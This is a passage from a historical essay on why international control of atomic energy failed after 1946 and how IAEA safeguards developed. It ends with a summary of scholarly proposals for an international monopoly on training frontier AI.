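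In *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov* (1946), sent on 26 November, Molotov asked Stalin, addressed by his alias Druzhkov, to approve a control commission within the framework of the Security Council. A week later Stalin told Molotov to insist on particular wording in an American draft resolution on disarmament, but to propose no additions because they would fail.

Stalin's remark about permanent inspection could suggest that he was designing a system he expected to live with. But Holloway, who introduced the collection, thinks Stalin and Molotov may not have believed an agreement was possible, or even wanted one. They had good reason to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative, because this would deny the United States a political victory. The timing supports Holloway, since Molotov asked for the inspection clause in reply to criticism, and Stalin's advice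 in December was about what would pass.

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the scientific adviser who wrote to Beria and Molotov that October, also complained that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. This was a criticism of its tactics, and it is compatible with either reading. In public, Soviet delegates objected that the American plan would serve one country. They had some grounds for this, because the Authority would have needed people who knew how to run large atomic plants, and in 1946 nearly all of them were American.

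The most direct statement from a Soviet participant came about forty years later, when Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko had negotiated on Stalin's behalf and knew the policy well, but he was speaking from memory, and Holloway takes the remark from a biography that Gromyko's son published in 2009. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. He did not say what Stalin would have done if he had expected Truman to give them up.

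### What the Soviet record leaves open

The documents show that Stalin began a crash programme before the United States proposed any plan for international control, kept it going throughout the talks, and personally supervised what his diplomats said about control. Historians infer his reasons and what he might have accepted. The earliest of the cables released in 2020 is dated 27 October 1946, so they do not show how the Soviet leaders chose their first response to Baruch in June. None of them shows Stalin considering whether to let foreigners into Soviet plants if the Americans destroyed their bombs.

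Access to the archives has improved, though unevenly. In the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994), Holloway wrote that the most important collections were closed because Stalin had let so few people handle nuclear policy, though archives had released some documents from these collections or given copies to individual scholars. In 1992 the atomic ministry had an issue of a Russian journal withdrawn just before it was due to publish a set of papers on atomic espionage. The ministry argued that two of the papers, including one that described the design of the American plutonium bomb, might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

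President Yeltsin later set up a commission to declassify records, and by 2018 Holloway thought the sources on the programme up to the mid-1950s were very extensive. He said they would change some things in his book but not the fundamental story. The record of how Stalin decided what to say at the United Nations is much thinner. Further releases might not add much to it, because Stalin made so many decisions orally.

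### The case that Stalin would have refused any plan

Holloway began his book sympathetic to Niels Bohr's hopes for an early approach to Moscow but had changed his mind by the end. He concluded that the American monopoly on the bomb worried Stalin more than the bomb itself, and that Stalin saw a Soviet bomb as the obvious remedy. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway as saying that Stalin would have regarded the bomb as "a factor in the balance of power" even if Truman had never tried to use it for political pressure.

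Stalin did not expect the United States to attack soon. He could see that it was sending its soldiers home, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets that it had only a handful of bombs. Stalin may have had a better idea of the American stockpile in 1946 than Truman did. He expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, and was funding rockets, radar and jet aircraft as well as the bomb to prepare for it. An American promise of good behaviour would have done little to reassure him, because he was planning decades ahead.

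International ownership would also have ended the American monopoly, so in principle it could have solved Stalin's problem. But it would have brought foreigners into the country and left him without the bomb in a future war, while building his own bomb avoided both drawbacks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory and saw scientific exchange as a way to extract knowledge from the Americans. He also does not seem to have feared an arms race, because he thought he could catch up or make do with a larger army.

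Craig and Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), agree that Stalin was set on having a bomb. They also argue more generally that half measures of control would have protected nobody. In their view, a country could be safe only under an international government strong enough to stop any other country from building bombs, and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have surrendered that much sovereignty. According to Times Higher Education's review, they conclude that the obstacles were insurmountable.

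The crash programme proves that Stalin wanted a bomb in a world without an agreement, but it does not prove that he would have kept building under every possible agreement. Even a leader willing to trade the programme away would have wanted it as insurance while the talks went on. Likewise, the United States went on making bombs in 1946, which does not prove that it would have kept making them under every agreement. Stalin's aversion to foreign inspectors is stronger evidence that he would have refused, since any agreement the Americans could trust would have required them. Even the detailed Soviet proposals of June 1947 would have given inspectors only periodic visits.

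### The case that the United States wasted a chance

Other writers put more of the blame on Washington. James Chace, in the essay that Omnilogy reposted, argues that if Truman had followed the approach Stimson and Acheson favoured in September 1945, the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" to check the spread of nuclear weapons. Stimson wanted to approach Moscow directly and offer a halt to bomb-making on both sides.

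Chace's claim is hard to reconcile with what Stalin was doing that month. The decree on the bomb was a few weeks old, and a halt would have frozen the Soviet programme at the laboratory stage while the Americans kept the plants they had already built. Stimson's offer to impound the American bombs would have made a halt easier to accept, but Stalin and Truman would each have had to take the other's promise on trust.

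There is clearer evidence that the United States never found out what Stalin would accept. Holloway finds it striking that the two governments did not discuss the substance of international control between Hiroshima and the opening of the UN talks ten months later. The Moscow conference of December 1945 settled only where and how they would talk. Once the talks began, the American side considered no concessions on its overall proposal, according to the history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office.

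The Americans later made at least one attempt to talk to Stalin more directly. *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (Dekanozov, 1946) reports that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, called on Dekanozov on 18 November. Smith had just seen Truman twice in Washington and wanted to explain the President's views on atomic control to Stalin and take back his reply. Stalin was away in Sochi. None of the other cables in the 2020 collection records a meeting between Smith and Stalin, and less than three weeks later Baruch put the American plan forward in New York for the UNAEC's report.

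Zaidi and Dafoe draw on two histories that help to explain why Washington did not explore an agreement further: Barton Bernstein's article *The Quest for Security* (1974) and, above all, Gregg Herken's book *The Winning Weapon*. Many American officials believed that the monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage and that even holding talks might reduce it. Few were thinking beyond the next decade, and most were confident of staying ahead. Herken also shows that Baruch left himself little room to compromise on the veto, because he had so often told the public and Congress that his position on it was essential.

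Bernstein found that American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home than examining the plans for international control. A reviewer in the Texas National Security Review suggests that the government may have missed early opportunities to control the arms race because it sidelined scientists after the war. But Oppenheimer, the scientist who most influenced the American plan, had thought it incompatible with the Soviet system even before Baruch presented it.

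Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French adviser who helped reject the Soviet proposals of 1947, later saw them as the lost opportunity. In the IAEA Bulletin (1986) he wrote that they closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have promised not to make nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their nuclear plants. He thought that if the UNAEC had agreed on the principles of such a treaty in 1948, and every country had joined, the arms race could have been much slower or might not have happened.

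Gromyko's scheme and the 1968 treaty were similar on inspection but treated existing weapons very differently. The treaty let countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while Gromyko's scheme required the Americans to give up their bombs first. In 1948 the treaty's terms would have let only the United States keep nuclear weapons, and Stalin's main aim was to end the American monopoly. The proposals might still have been worth exploring.

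Testing Soviet intentions would have carried some risk. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that long negotiations could have slowed the American programme and revealed the secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Truman would also have raised public hopes that he could not fulfil. These risks seem modest compared with the possible gain, at least for informal, non-binding talks. The criticism that Washington failed to test Soviet intentions is therefore much better supported than the claim that a deal was possible.

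### Obstacles on both sides

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more obstacles than it took to prevent an agreement. Some were structural, such as the order of steps and the conflict between inspection and military secrecy. Support was also weak in both governments, they trusted each other less as 1946 went on, and American policymaking was confused. Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement, and that even a signed agreement might soon have collapsed.

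This is probably the best summary of the episode, but the obstacles were not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves say that the structural problems tended to produce both the confusion and the lack of support. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agreement needed a safe order of steps, American willingness and Soviet willingness, each with a 20 per cent chance. If the three were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be less than 1 per cent. But if a safe order of steps raised the chance of willingness on each side to 60 per cent, the overall chance would be about 7 per cent. That is still low, but it would have made the order of steps much more worth working on than the first figure suggests.

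The structural argument also does not depend on Stalin having been unusually suspicious, which makes it more useful than one based on one man's character. But it leaves out how strongly each government wanted to overcome the problem, and neither tried very hard.

### The crises of early 1946

Relations worsened quickly while American officials were writing their plan. In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring had been at work in Canada, where Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy, had defected the previous September. One member, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had worked on the wartime bomb project and given the Soviets samples of uranium. In March the Soviet Union kept troops in northern Iran past the date by which it had agreed to withdraw them. Gromyko walked out of the Security Council on 27 March when it insisted on discussing the matter, and the State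 Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report the next day.

Craig and Radchenko think the spy case was very important because news of it made it politically ruinous for an American leader to propose sharing anything atomic with Moscow. In *The Nuclear Age*, a review of their book, Bischof (2010) also describes how the spying limited Truman's options at home. Not all historians agree. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley for the view that the discovery of atomic espionage undermined American trust, and Herken for the opposite view.

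The Canadian prime minister told Truman about Gouzenko at the end of September 1945. Truman's government still joined the Washington declaration in November and took its proposal to Moscow in December, so learning of the spying did not make it give up on international control. The publicity in February 1946 probably mattered more. Truman chose Baruch the following month, and Congress passed the restrictive Atomic Energy Act that summer. Truman would have needed the Senate's approval even without the spy case, but he might not have needed such a cautious negotiator.

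The crisis in Iran raised a question that any plan of control would also raise, which was whether the Soviet government would keep an agreement about what it did on other countries' territory. It withdrew its troops in May, under pressure, so one could conclude either that the Security Council had helped to make it comply or that it had broken an agreement until somebody objected.

American officials had been losing confidence in Stalin over Poland and Romania since early 1945. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks that Truman's decision to cut off wartime aid that year hardened attitudes in Moscow. The bomb then made the dispute over Eastern Europe worse. If Pechatnov is right, Stalin took a harder line on Romania partly to show that the bomb did not frighten him, and American officials saw this as evidence that they could not trust him with an atomic agreement. Craig and Radchenko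 also think that Stalin first responded to Hiroshima by hardening his policy.

Stalin decided to build a bomb before the spy case became public and before the dispute over Iran came to a head, so these crises cannot explain his decision. They mainly affected what an American government could offer and still win Senate approval.

### If Truman or Roosevelt had approached Stalin before Hiroshima

An approach before August 1945 would have had one clear advantage over any later one, because the Soviet programme was still a modest research project that Stalin could have halted without giving up much. Craig and Radchenko trace the first signs of the split to the 1943 decision to keep the bomb secret from Moscow, according to Skorobogatov's review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. An offer made before then would have come when the two countries were fighting a common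 enemy and Stalin was not yet worried about an American monopoly.

Bohr's proposal could have led to international control only if Stalin had believed that the United States would give up a weapon it was spending heavily to build, and had accepted foreign inspection in return for shared control. An American President would also have had to want such a deal. Roosevelt had turned Bohr down, and Craig and Radchenko argue that he intended to use the bomb as a diplomatic instrument. They think Truman was more inclined to cooperate with the Soviets when he took office than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life. If they are right, agreement would have been no more likely had Roosevelt lived.

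Telling Stalin about the American bomb might even have sped up the Soviet one. Beria had doubted his spies' reports, and an official announcement would have confirmed them. According to Holloway, three Soviet memoirs record that after Truman's vague remark at Potsdam, Stalin said the Soviet Union would have to hurry its work or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace. Truman's hint, which came with no offer, seems to have sped up the Soviet work.

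Holloway thinks Truman should have told Stalin more at Potsdam. Truman could have said that each country knew the other was working on a bomb, that the Americans planned to use theirs against Japan, and that the two governments would have to discuss what to do afterwards. Holloway expects that Stalin would still have built his own bomb, but thinks a frank statement might have reduced the bitterness the bomb caused between the two countries. He admits that Stalin might have taken it as a threat.

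### If Baruch had presented the report unchanged

The American government could easily have sent the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the UNAEC without the penalties and the demand about the veto. That would have been less provocative and deprived Gromyko of his best argument, that the United States was attacking the UN Charter.

The Soviet Union would probably have refused the Acheson-Lilienthal report even without Baruch's additions, because in 1947 it rejected international ownership itself, which the report had proposed. The unchanged report would also have kept much the same order of steps.

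In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), the sociologist Edward Shils described secrecy and the veto as two defences on which the Soviet Union relied. He added that Moscow had apparently never seriously studied the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. As written, the report would have left the veto alone but removed much of the secrecy. Secrecy was probably more valuable to Stalin, because a veto could not stop an American air force that knew where his plants were.

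The Senate would also have had to approve a treaty without penalties, in the year of the Canadian spy case. Truman might have won its approval with Baruch's support, but Baruch would not present a plan he had not shaped. Dropping his changes would most likely have led to a longer and more useful negotiation. Between June 1946 and June 1947, the Soviets moved from proposing no inspection to proposing a fairly detailed system, despite the quarrel over the veto. Without that quarrel they might have moved sooner, when some Americans were still willing to listen, but there is no sign that they would have accepted international ownership.

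### If Stalin had died in 1945

The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". Stalin made Soviet atomic policy almost alone and gave his diplomats little freedom, so any agreement depended mainly on his consent.

The men around Stalin were not very different from him. Molotov, a likely successor, was sometimes more flexible. In September 1945 he let France and China join the discussion of peace treaties in London, which he soon regretted, and he advised Stalin to accept Truman's invitation for Marshal Zhukov to visit the United States. These were small courtesies compared with admitting foreign inspectors. Beria, another likely successor, ran the bomb programme and would have had a personal interest in finishing it.

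When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors kept the weapons. They tested a hydrogen bomb five months later, as the Cold War International History Project recounts. Khrushchev later spoke of a choice between peaceful coexistence and the most destructive war in history, but he did not offer to hand Soviet weapons to an international body. By then the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for several years, so it had more to give up than in 1945. If a new leadership had taken over in 1945, it would have had a small programme and a ruined country to rebuild, and it might have considered halting the programme in return for American aid. International control would still have required that leadership to accept a lesser place in the world than the United States, and Truman to make the offer quickly.

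Zaidi and Dafoe think control might have worked in five distant possibilities. In one, the Soviet Union was content with junior status. In another, the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. They also suggest that equal strength in conventional and nuclear forces would have made a balanced bargain easier to reach. Later history gives this idea some support, since the two governments signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. But that agreement left both countries with thousands of nuclear weapons.

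In the fourth possibility, leaders on both sides are far more worried about a long-term arms race than they actually were. In the fifth, the United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats, which would have been control by one country rather than the international control the UNAEC was discussing. Only the fourth depended mainly on what people believed, so it is the only one that scientists such as Bohr could have brought about by argument.

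## From international ownership to the inspections of the IAEA

By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had atomic bombs, and American officials no longer expected to abolish them. David Fischer, an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from its founding in 1957 until 1981, writes in *History of the IAEA* that these officials thought it was too late to check whether either side had hidden a stock of weapons or fissile material. The IAEA grew out of a proposal for an agency that would hold a small part of the world's fissile material. It now has inspection agreements with most countries, many of which have no nuclear plants, but it runs no reactors or enrichment plants of its own.

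### Eisenhower's bank of fissile material

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a new atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his speech *Atoms for Peace* (1953). He asked the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet government, to contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and especially electricity generation.

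Eisenhower asked much less of both powers than Baruch had. Neither would have to hand over a mine or a plant, admit foreign geologists or give up its veto. The agency could check a contribution by weighing and testing it on delivery. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, and he thought a great virtue of the plan was that it could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause. If one side stopped contributing, the other would have lost only what it had already given.

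The bank was also supposed to slow the arms race. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that its chief purpose was to draw down both stockpiles until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. But both countries could replace the material they gave, and they would have found it hard to agree on amounts. Suppose the United States had 100 units of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 10. If each gave 5, the American lead would grow from 10:1 to 19:1. If each gave half, the United States would give ten times as much. Eisenhower left the ratio to be settled in private talks.

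The disarmament aim soon faded. In May 1954 the State Department told Molotov that it had not intended the agency as a way to control atomic weapons, according to the law journal article *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957). Bechhoefer and Stein had both worked on the American side of the negotiations.

### The Soviet change of position

The Soviet government at first insisted, as it had in 1946, that a ban on atomic weapons come before anything else. Molotov also objected that an agency that spread power reactors would also spread plutonium for bombs, a danger the American consultants had seen in 1946. Fischer quotes the American official Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the problem better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread, the best answer the Americans had was that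 "ways could be found".

The Americans decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union, which left little reason for a bank. In November 1954 their UN ambassador suggested that the agency might instead be a clearing house that arranged transfers between countries without holding any material. But the Soviet Union had already indicated that it might discuss the agency separately from disarmament. In July 1955 it joined the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of fissile material. The Soviets hoped for political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

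By October 1955 the Soviet government had also agreed that inspectors could visit countries that received the agency's help. Bechhoefer and Stein call this a complete reversal, at least "on the surface". The Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing, because it did not expect to need such help and so would not have to admit inspectors. At the final conference in 1956 its delegate, Georgy Zarubin, still complained that the inspections infringed the sovereignty of poorer countries. He said they would mean something only if they came with a ban on atomic weapons and also applied to the countries supplying the material. The Soviet Union voted for the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, anyway.

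### India's objections

American officials had doubts too. Fischer recounts that John Hall, who ran international affairs at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should abandon the programme, since spreading reactors made it harder to control bombs. He concluded that it should continue, because otherwise other suppliers would sell reactors with fewer conditions.

Eight countries wrote the first full draft of the Statute, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined them for the second in early 1956. The United States proposed detailed rules for safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to check that countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons. India led the opposition. It wanted the agency to account only for fissile material that the agency itself supplied, not for natural uranium or any plutonium that reactors made from it. India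 also objected to a clause that let the agency decide what happened to the plutonium, arguing that this would give the agency permanent power over a country's economic life. The Americans replied that plutonium still had few peaceful uses, so countries would build up stocks that were useful only for bombs.

Many developing countries feared that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*. The 82-country conference in New York that autumn spent about half its debates on safeguards and reached a compromise. Natural uranium remained subject to accounting. A country could keep as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors it had built or was building. It would deposit the rest with the agency, which had to return it when the country had a use for it.

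At Thailand's suggestion, the conference also let any country volunteer its own atomic activities for inspection. Bechhoefer and Stein note that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported this but gave no sign that they would volunteer theirs. The conference adopted the Statute unanimously, and 70 countries signed it on 26 October 1956.

### Powers from 1946 that the IAEA hardly used

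The IAEA Statute contains weaker versions of several powers that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have given the Atomic Development Authority:

| Matter | The Authority, 1946 | The IAEA Statute | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Owns all of it | May store what members choose to provide | The IAEA held almost none until 2019 |
| Plants | Owns and runs all dangerous ones | May acquire plants if others are inadequate | The IAEA set up laboratories, but no reactors or enrichment plants |
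| Plutonium | Makes and keeps it | May require countries under safeguards to deposit any surplus | Governments never put this into effect |
| Location | Spreads plants among countries | Must not store large amounts in any one country or region | The IAEA had no large stores to spread |

Bechhoefer and Stein suggested storing the material on an island, where guards could dump it into the sea if someone tried to seize it.

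A country accepted inspection when it received help through the IAEA or asked for safeguards, not merely by joining. If inspectors found a violation, the IAEA's board would report it to the United Nations, and could stop any help and ask for the return of any material supplied. Only the Security Council could do more, and its permanent members kept the veto that Baruch had wanted them to waive.

The United States promised the new agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a hundred times the Soviet offer, but few countries wanted it. Uranium was plentiful by 1957, and cheap nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had thought. Many members of Congress also preferred to supply chosen countries directly, under American inspection, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. Fischer recalls that for several years the IAEA had "no safeguards and nothing to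 safeguard". It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought power reactors nominally through the IAEA because they wanted to distance themselves from the real supplier.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and material accounting

American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. Both governments wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and in 1968 they and Britain opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) do not have to accept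 safeguards and may keep their weapons for the time being, but any that join must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Inspectors check a country's nuclear material much as auditors check a company's money. For each plant they work out

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 380 and ends with 118, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have stolen them, or the measurements may be wrong.

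The IAEA judges such losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for waste in manufacture.

Inspectors also have to notice in time that material is missing. The IAEA bases its goals on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. It assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made the other components, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The usual goal is to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used reactor fuel, and a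 year for low-enriched uranium. But the IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly check might come too late. The consultants of 1946 had hoped for at least a year's warning.

Accounting works well at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count and seal whole fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. A large commercial plant of this kind might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its annual balance had a standard error of 1 per cent, the error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent. They therefore also rely on cameras, seals, their own instruments and frequent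 visits. Accounting alone still cannot protect such plants, as the UNAEC concluded in 1946.

None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons is under full safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for that year about the five recognised nuclear powers covered only "selected facilities", and these countries can withdraw material from them. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checked only particular materials and plants. North Korea has not admitted inspectors since 2009.

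### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the treaty. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found its declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had spent years secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including an electromagnetic one that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not been entitled to visit routinely. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the enriched fuel of its inspected research reactors. It planned to remove the fuel between inspections, but the war stopped the effort.

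The IAEA could already request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used this power to look for a secret programme. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to give inspectors more information and access. A country that accepts it must also tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its nuclear exports and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may pick up particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA (2022) describes a growing emphasis since 2001 on judging the "State as a whole" instead of each plant separately.

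These rules are closer to what Manson Benedict's committee thought necessary in 1946, when it wanted inspectors at every stage from the mine to the weapon. But the protocol is voluntary. Around 2020 it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to figures published by the American Nuclear Society.

### Later forms of shared ownership

Six Western European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. It legally owns the fissile material in its members' civil plants, but the firms that hold the material have an unlimited right to use it, so the ownership is largely a formality. Euratom's ownership also excludes material for defence, which left France free to build its bomb. Euratom's inspections matter more in practice. They supplement the IAEA's, and Argentina and Brazil similarly inspect each other through a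 joint agency, as Hiroshima for Peace describes.

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium jointly through a company called Urenco. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors in the 1970s. He took centrifuge designs home for Pakistan's bomb programme, and his network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, no country could lawfully have used that knowledge to build an enrichment plant.

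France protected its technology better in Eurodif, an enrichment company formed in 1973. Other countries, eventually including Iran, invested in a plant on French soil without learning how it worked. Iran never received any enriched uranium from it and later cited this as a reason to make its own.

The IAEA finally acquired something like Eisenhower's bank in 2019, at a metal plant in Kazakhstan. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium there, and countries that meet its conditions can buy from it if political trouble cuts off their usual supply. The reserve is only about enough to fill one large power reactor. A far larger amount of uranium moved from weapons to peaceful use without an international owner. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel.

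### Whether inspection has proved the 1946 report wrong

Fischer points out that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's conclusion about inspection conflicts with a basic premise of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on inspectors to check plants that nations run themselves. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and no country is known to have made a bomb from material that was under IAEA safeguards at the time. Only North Korea has joined the treaty and then built a bomb. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined, and inspectors were able to check its accounts afterwards.

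Inspections only partly explain why more countries have not built nuclear weapons. Fischer estimated in the 1990s that 40 to 50 countries could make a simple nuclear device, and he thought most of them held back for political reasons, such as having the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

Two cases also went much as the consultants had feared. One was North Korea, where inspectors found signs in 1992 that the government had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them investigate fully, expelled them in 2002, and used plutonium from its own reactor for a nuclear test in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but North Korea owned the plants and could use them as soon as the inspectors left.

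The treaty does not forbid Iran from enriching uranium. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level power stations need. Inspectors could measure the stock but could not establish what Iran intended to do with it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June.

The treaty's record is good evidence that inspection can help stop other countries from getting the bomb while a few keep theirs. The 1946 report addressed a harder problem, because under its plan no country would have had atomic weapons. A country that hides one bomb today faces others with thousands, but in a disarmed world it would be the only armed power. The Soviet proposals of 1947 would have tested inspection on the United States and the Soviet Union, but nobody has tried inspecting all of a great power's nuclear plants. Proposals to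 inspect AI developers on the model of the treaty lack the same evidence if they are meant to bind the leading countries.

Inspectors would now find it very hard to confirm that a great power had given up all its bombs. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that it could find 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than its records showed. Most of the difference was probably waste and measurement error, but 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350 bombs by the IAEA's standard.

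## International ownership of frontier AI

Some writers on AI want to revive the central idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, that an international body should carry out the most dangerous work itself. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) treat the idea most fully in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They call it an international monopoly and say governments should consider it again, but do not conclude it is the best choice.

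### Four options for governing military AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that professional norms and national standards can manage many of AI's risks, but they doubt that either would restrain governments competing for military power. For that problem they see four possible arrangements:

- A few leading powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and stop it from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.
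- Every country accepts limits on what it develops, and governments or an international agency check that the others comply.
- A single international body controls the most advanced AI.
- One country or company gets so far ahead that it dominates the rest.

They consider non-proliferation the most feasible option, because it has worked before and requires the least from the leading powers. But it would not be enough if those powers kept cutting corners on safety to outdo one another. That temptation faded with nuclear weapons, because a country that could already retaliate after any attack gained little from another warhead. Nobody knows whether the advantage from more powerful AI will level off in the same way.

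Verified limits would reduce more of the danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on the development of a powerful weapon for which they had no substitute. The major powers that accepted the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already had nuclear weapons, which were better deterrents. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in space, where few people thought they would be useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

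Their list of treaties since 1868 also includes two harder cases. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors check that they had scrapped their intermediate-range missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 subjects major powers, too, to intrusive inspections. Both fit the claim only because the countries involved could rely on other missiles or nuclear weapons instead. One can usually find some substitute in hindsight, so the historical pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears. The pattern also counts against an international monopoly, because no major power has ever handed a weapon of this kind to an international body.

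### Why a monopoly might need less monitoring

The main argument for a monopoly is close to the one the American consultants made in 1946. If countries may train AI models up to some limit, inspectors have to check what each large group of computers is doing, and a permitted training run can look much like a forbidden one. If only the international body may have such computers, inspectors mainly need to make sure nobody else has them. They would still have to track advanced chips but, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, would not have to supervise each country's training runs.

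A monopoly might also protect itself by staying far ahead. AI models are very expensive to train but cheap to use, which favours large developers, and a leader's models might help it improve faster than its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might give up hope of catching up. The market has not produced such a lead. In September 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 166 on a general index of capabilities and Anthropic's scored 164, according to *AI software progress*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

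Emery-Xu and colleagues raise serious objections to their own idea. The Baruch Plan failed, and they are far from certain that an updated version could succeed. The international body might seize power, or a group of countries might capture it and shut the others out. Poorer countries would have good reason to hesitate to trust rich ones with it. Every government would also want to know whether a rival could cheat.

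They suggest two safeguards against misuse. One is to design the computers so that a training run cannot start unless several major powers each supply a digital key. Researchers have only begun to explore whether this is possible. The other is to put the computers somewhere that any major power could bomb. Bombing them might stop a training run, but it would not destroy copies of a finished model that someone had already taken elsewhere.

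### The AGI consortium and the compute cap

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a more specific monopoly. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to prove them safe, and build more capable ones only if it succeeded. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.

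Everyone else would be under a moratorium. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs, check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether any of this is politically feasible.

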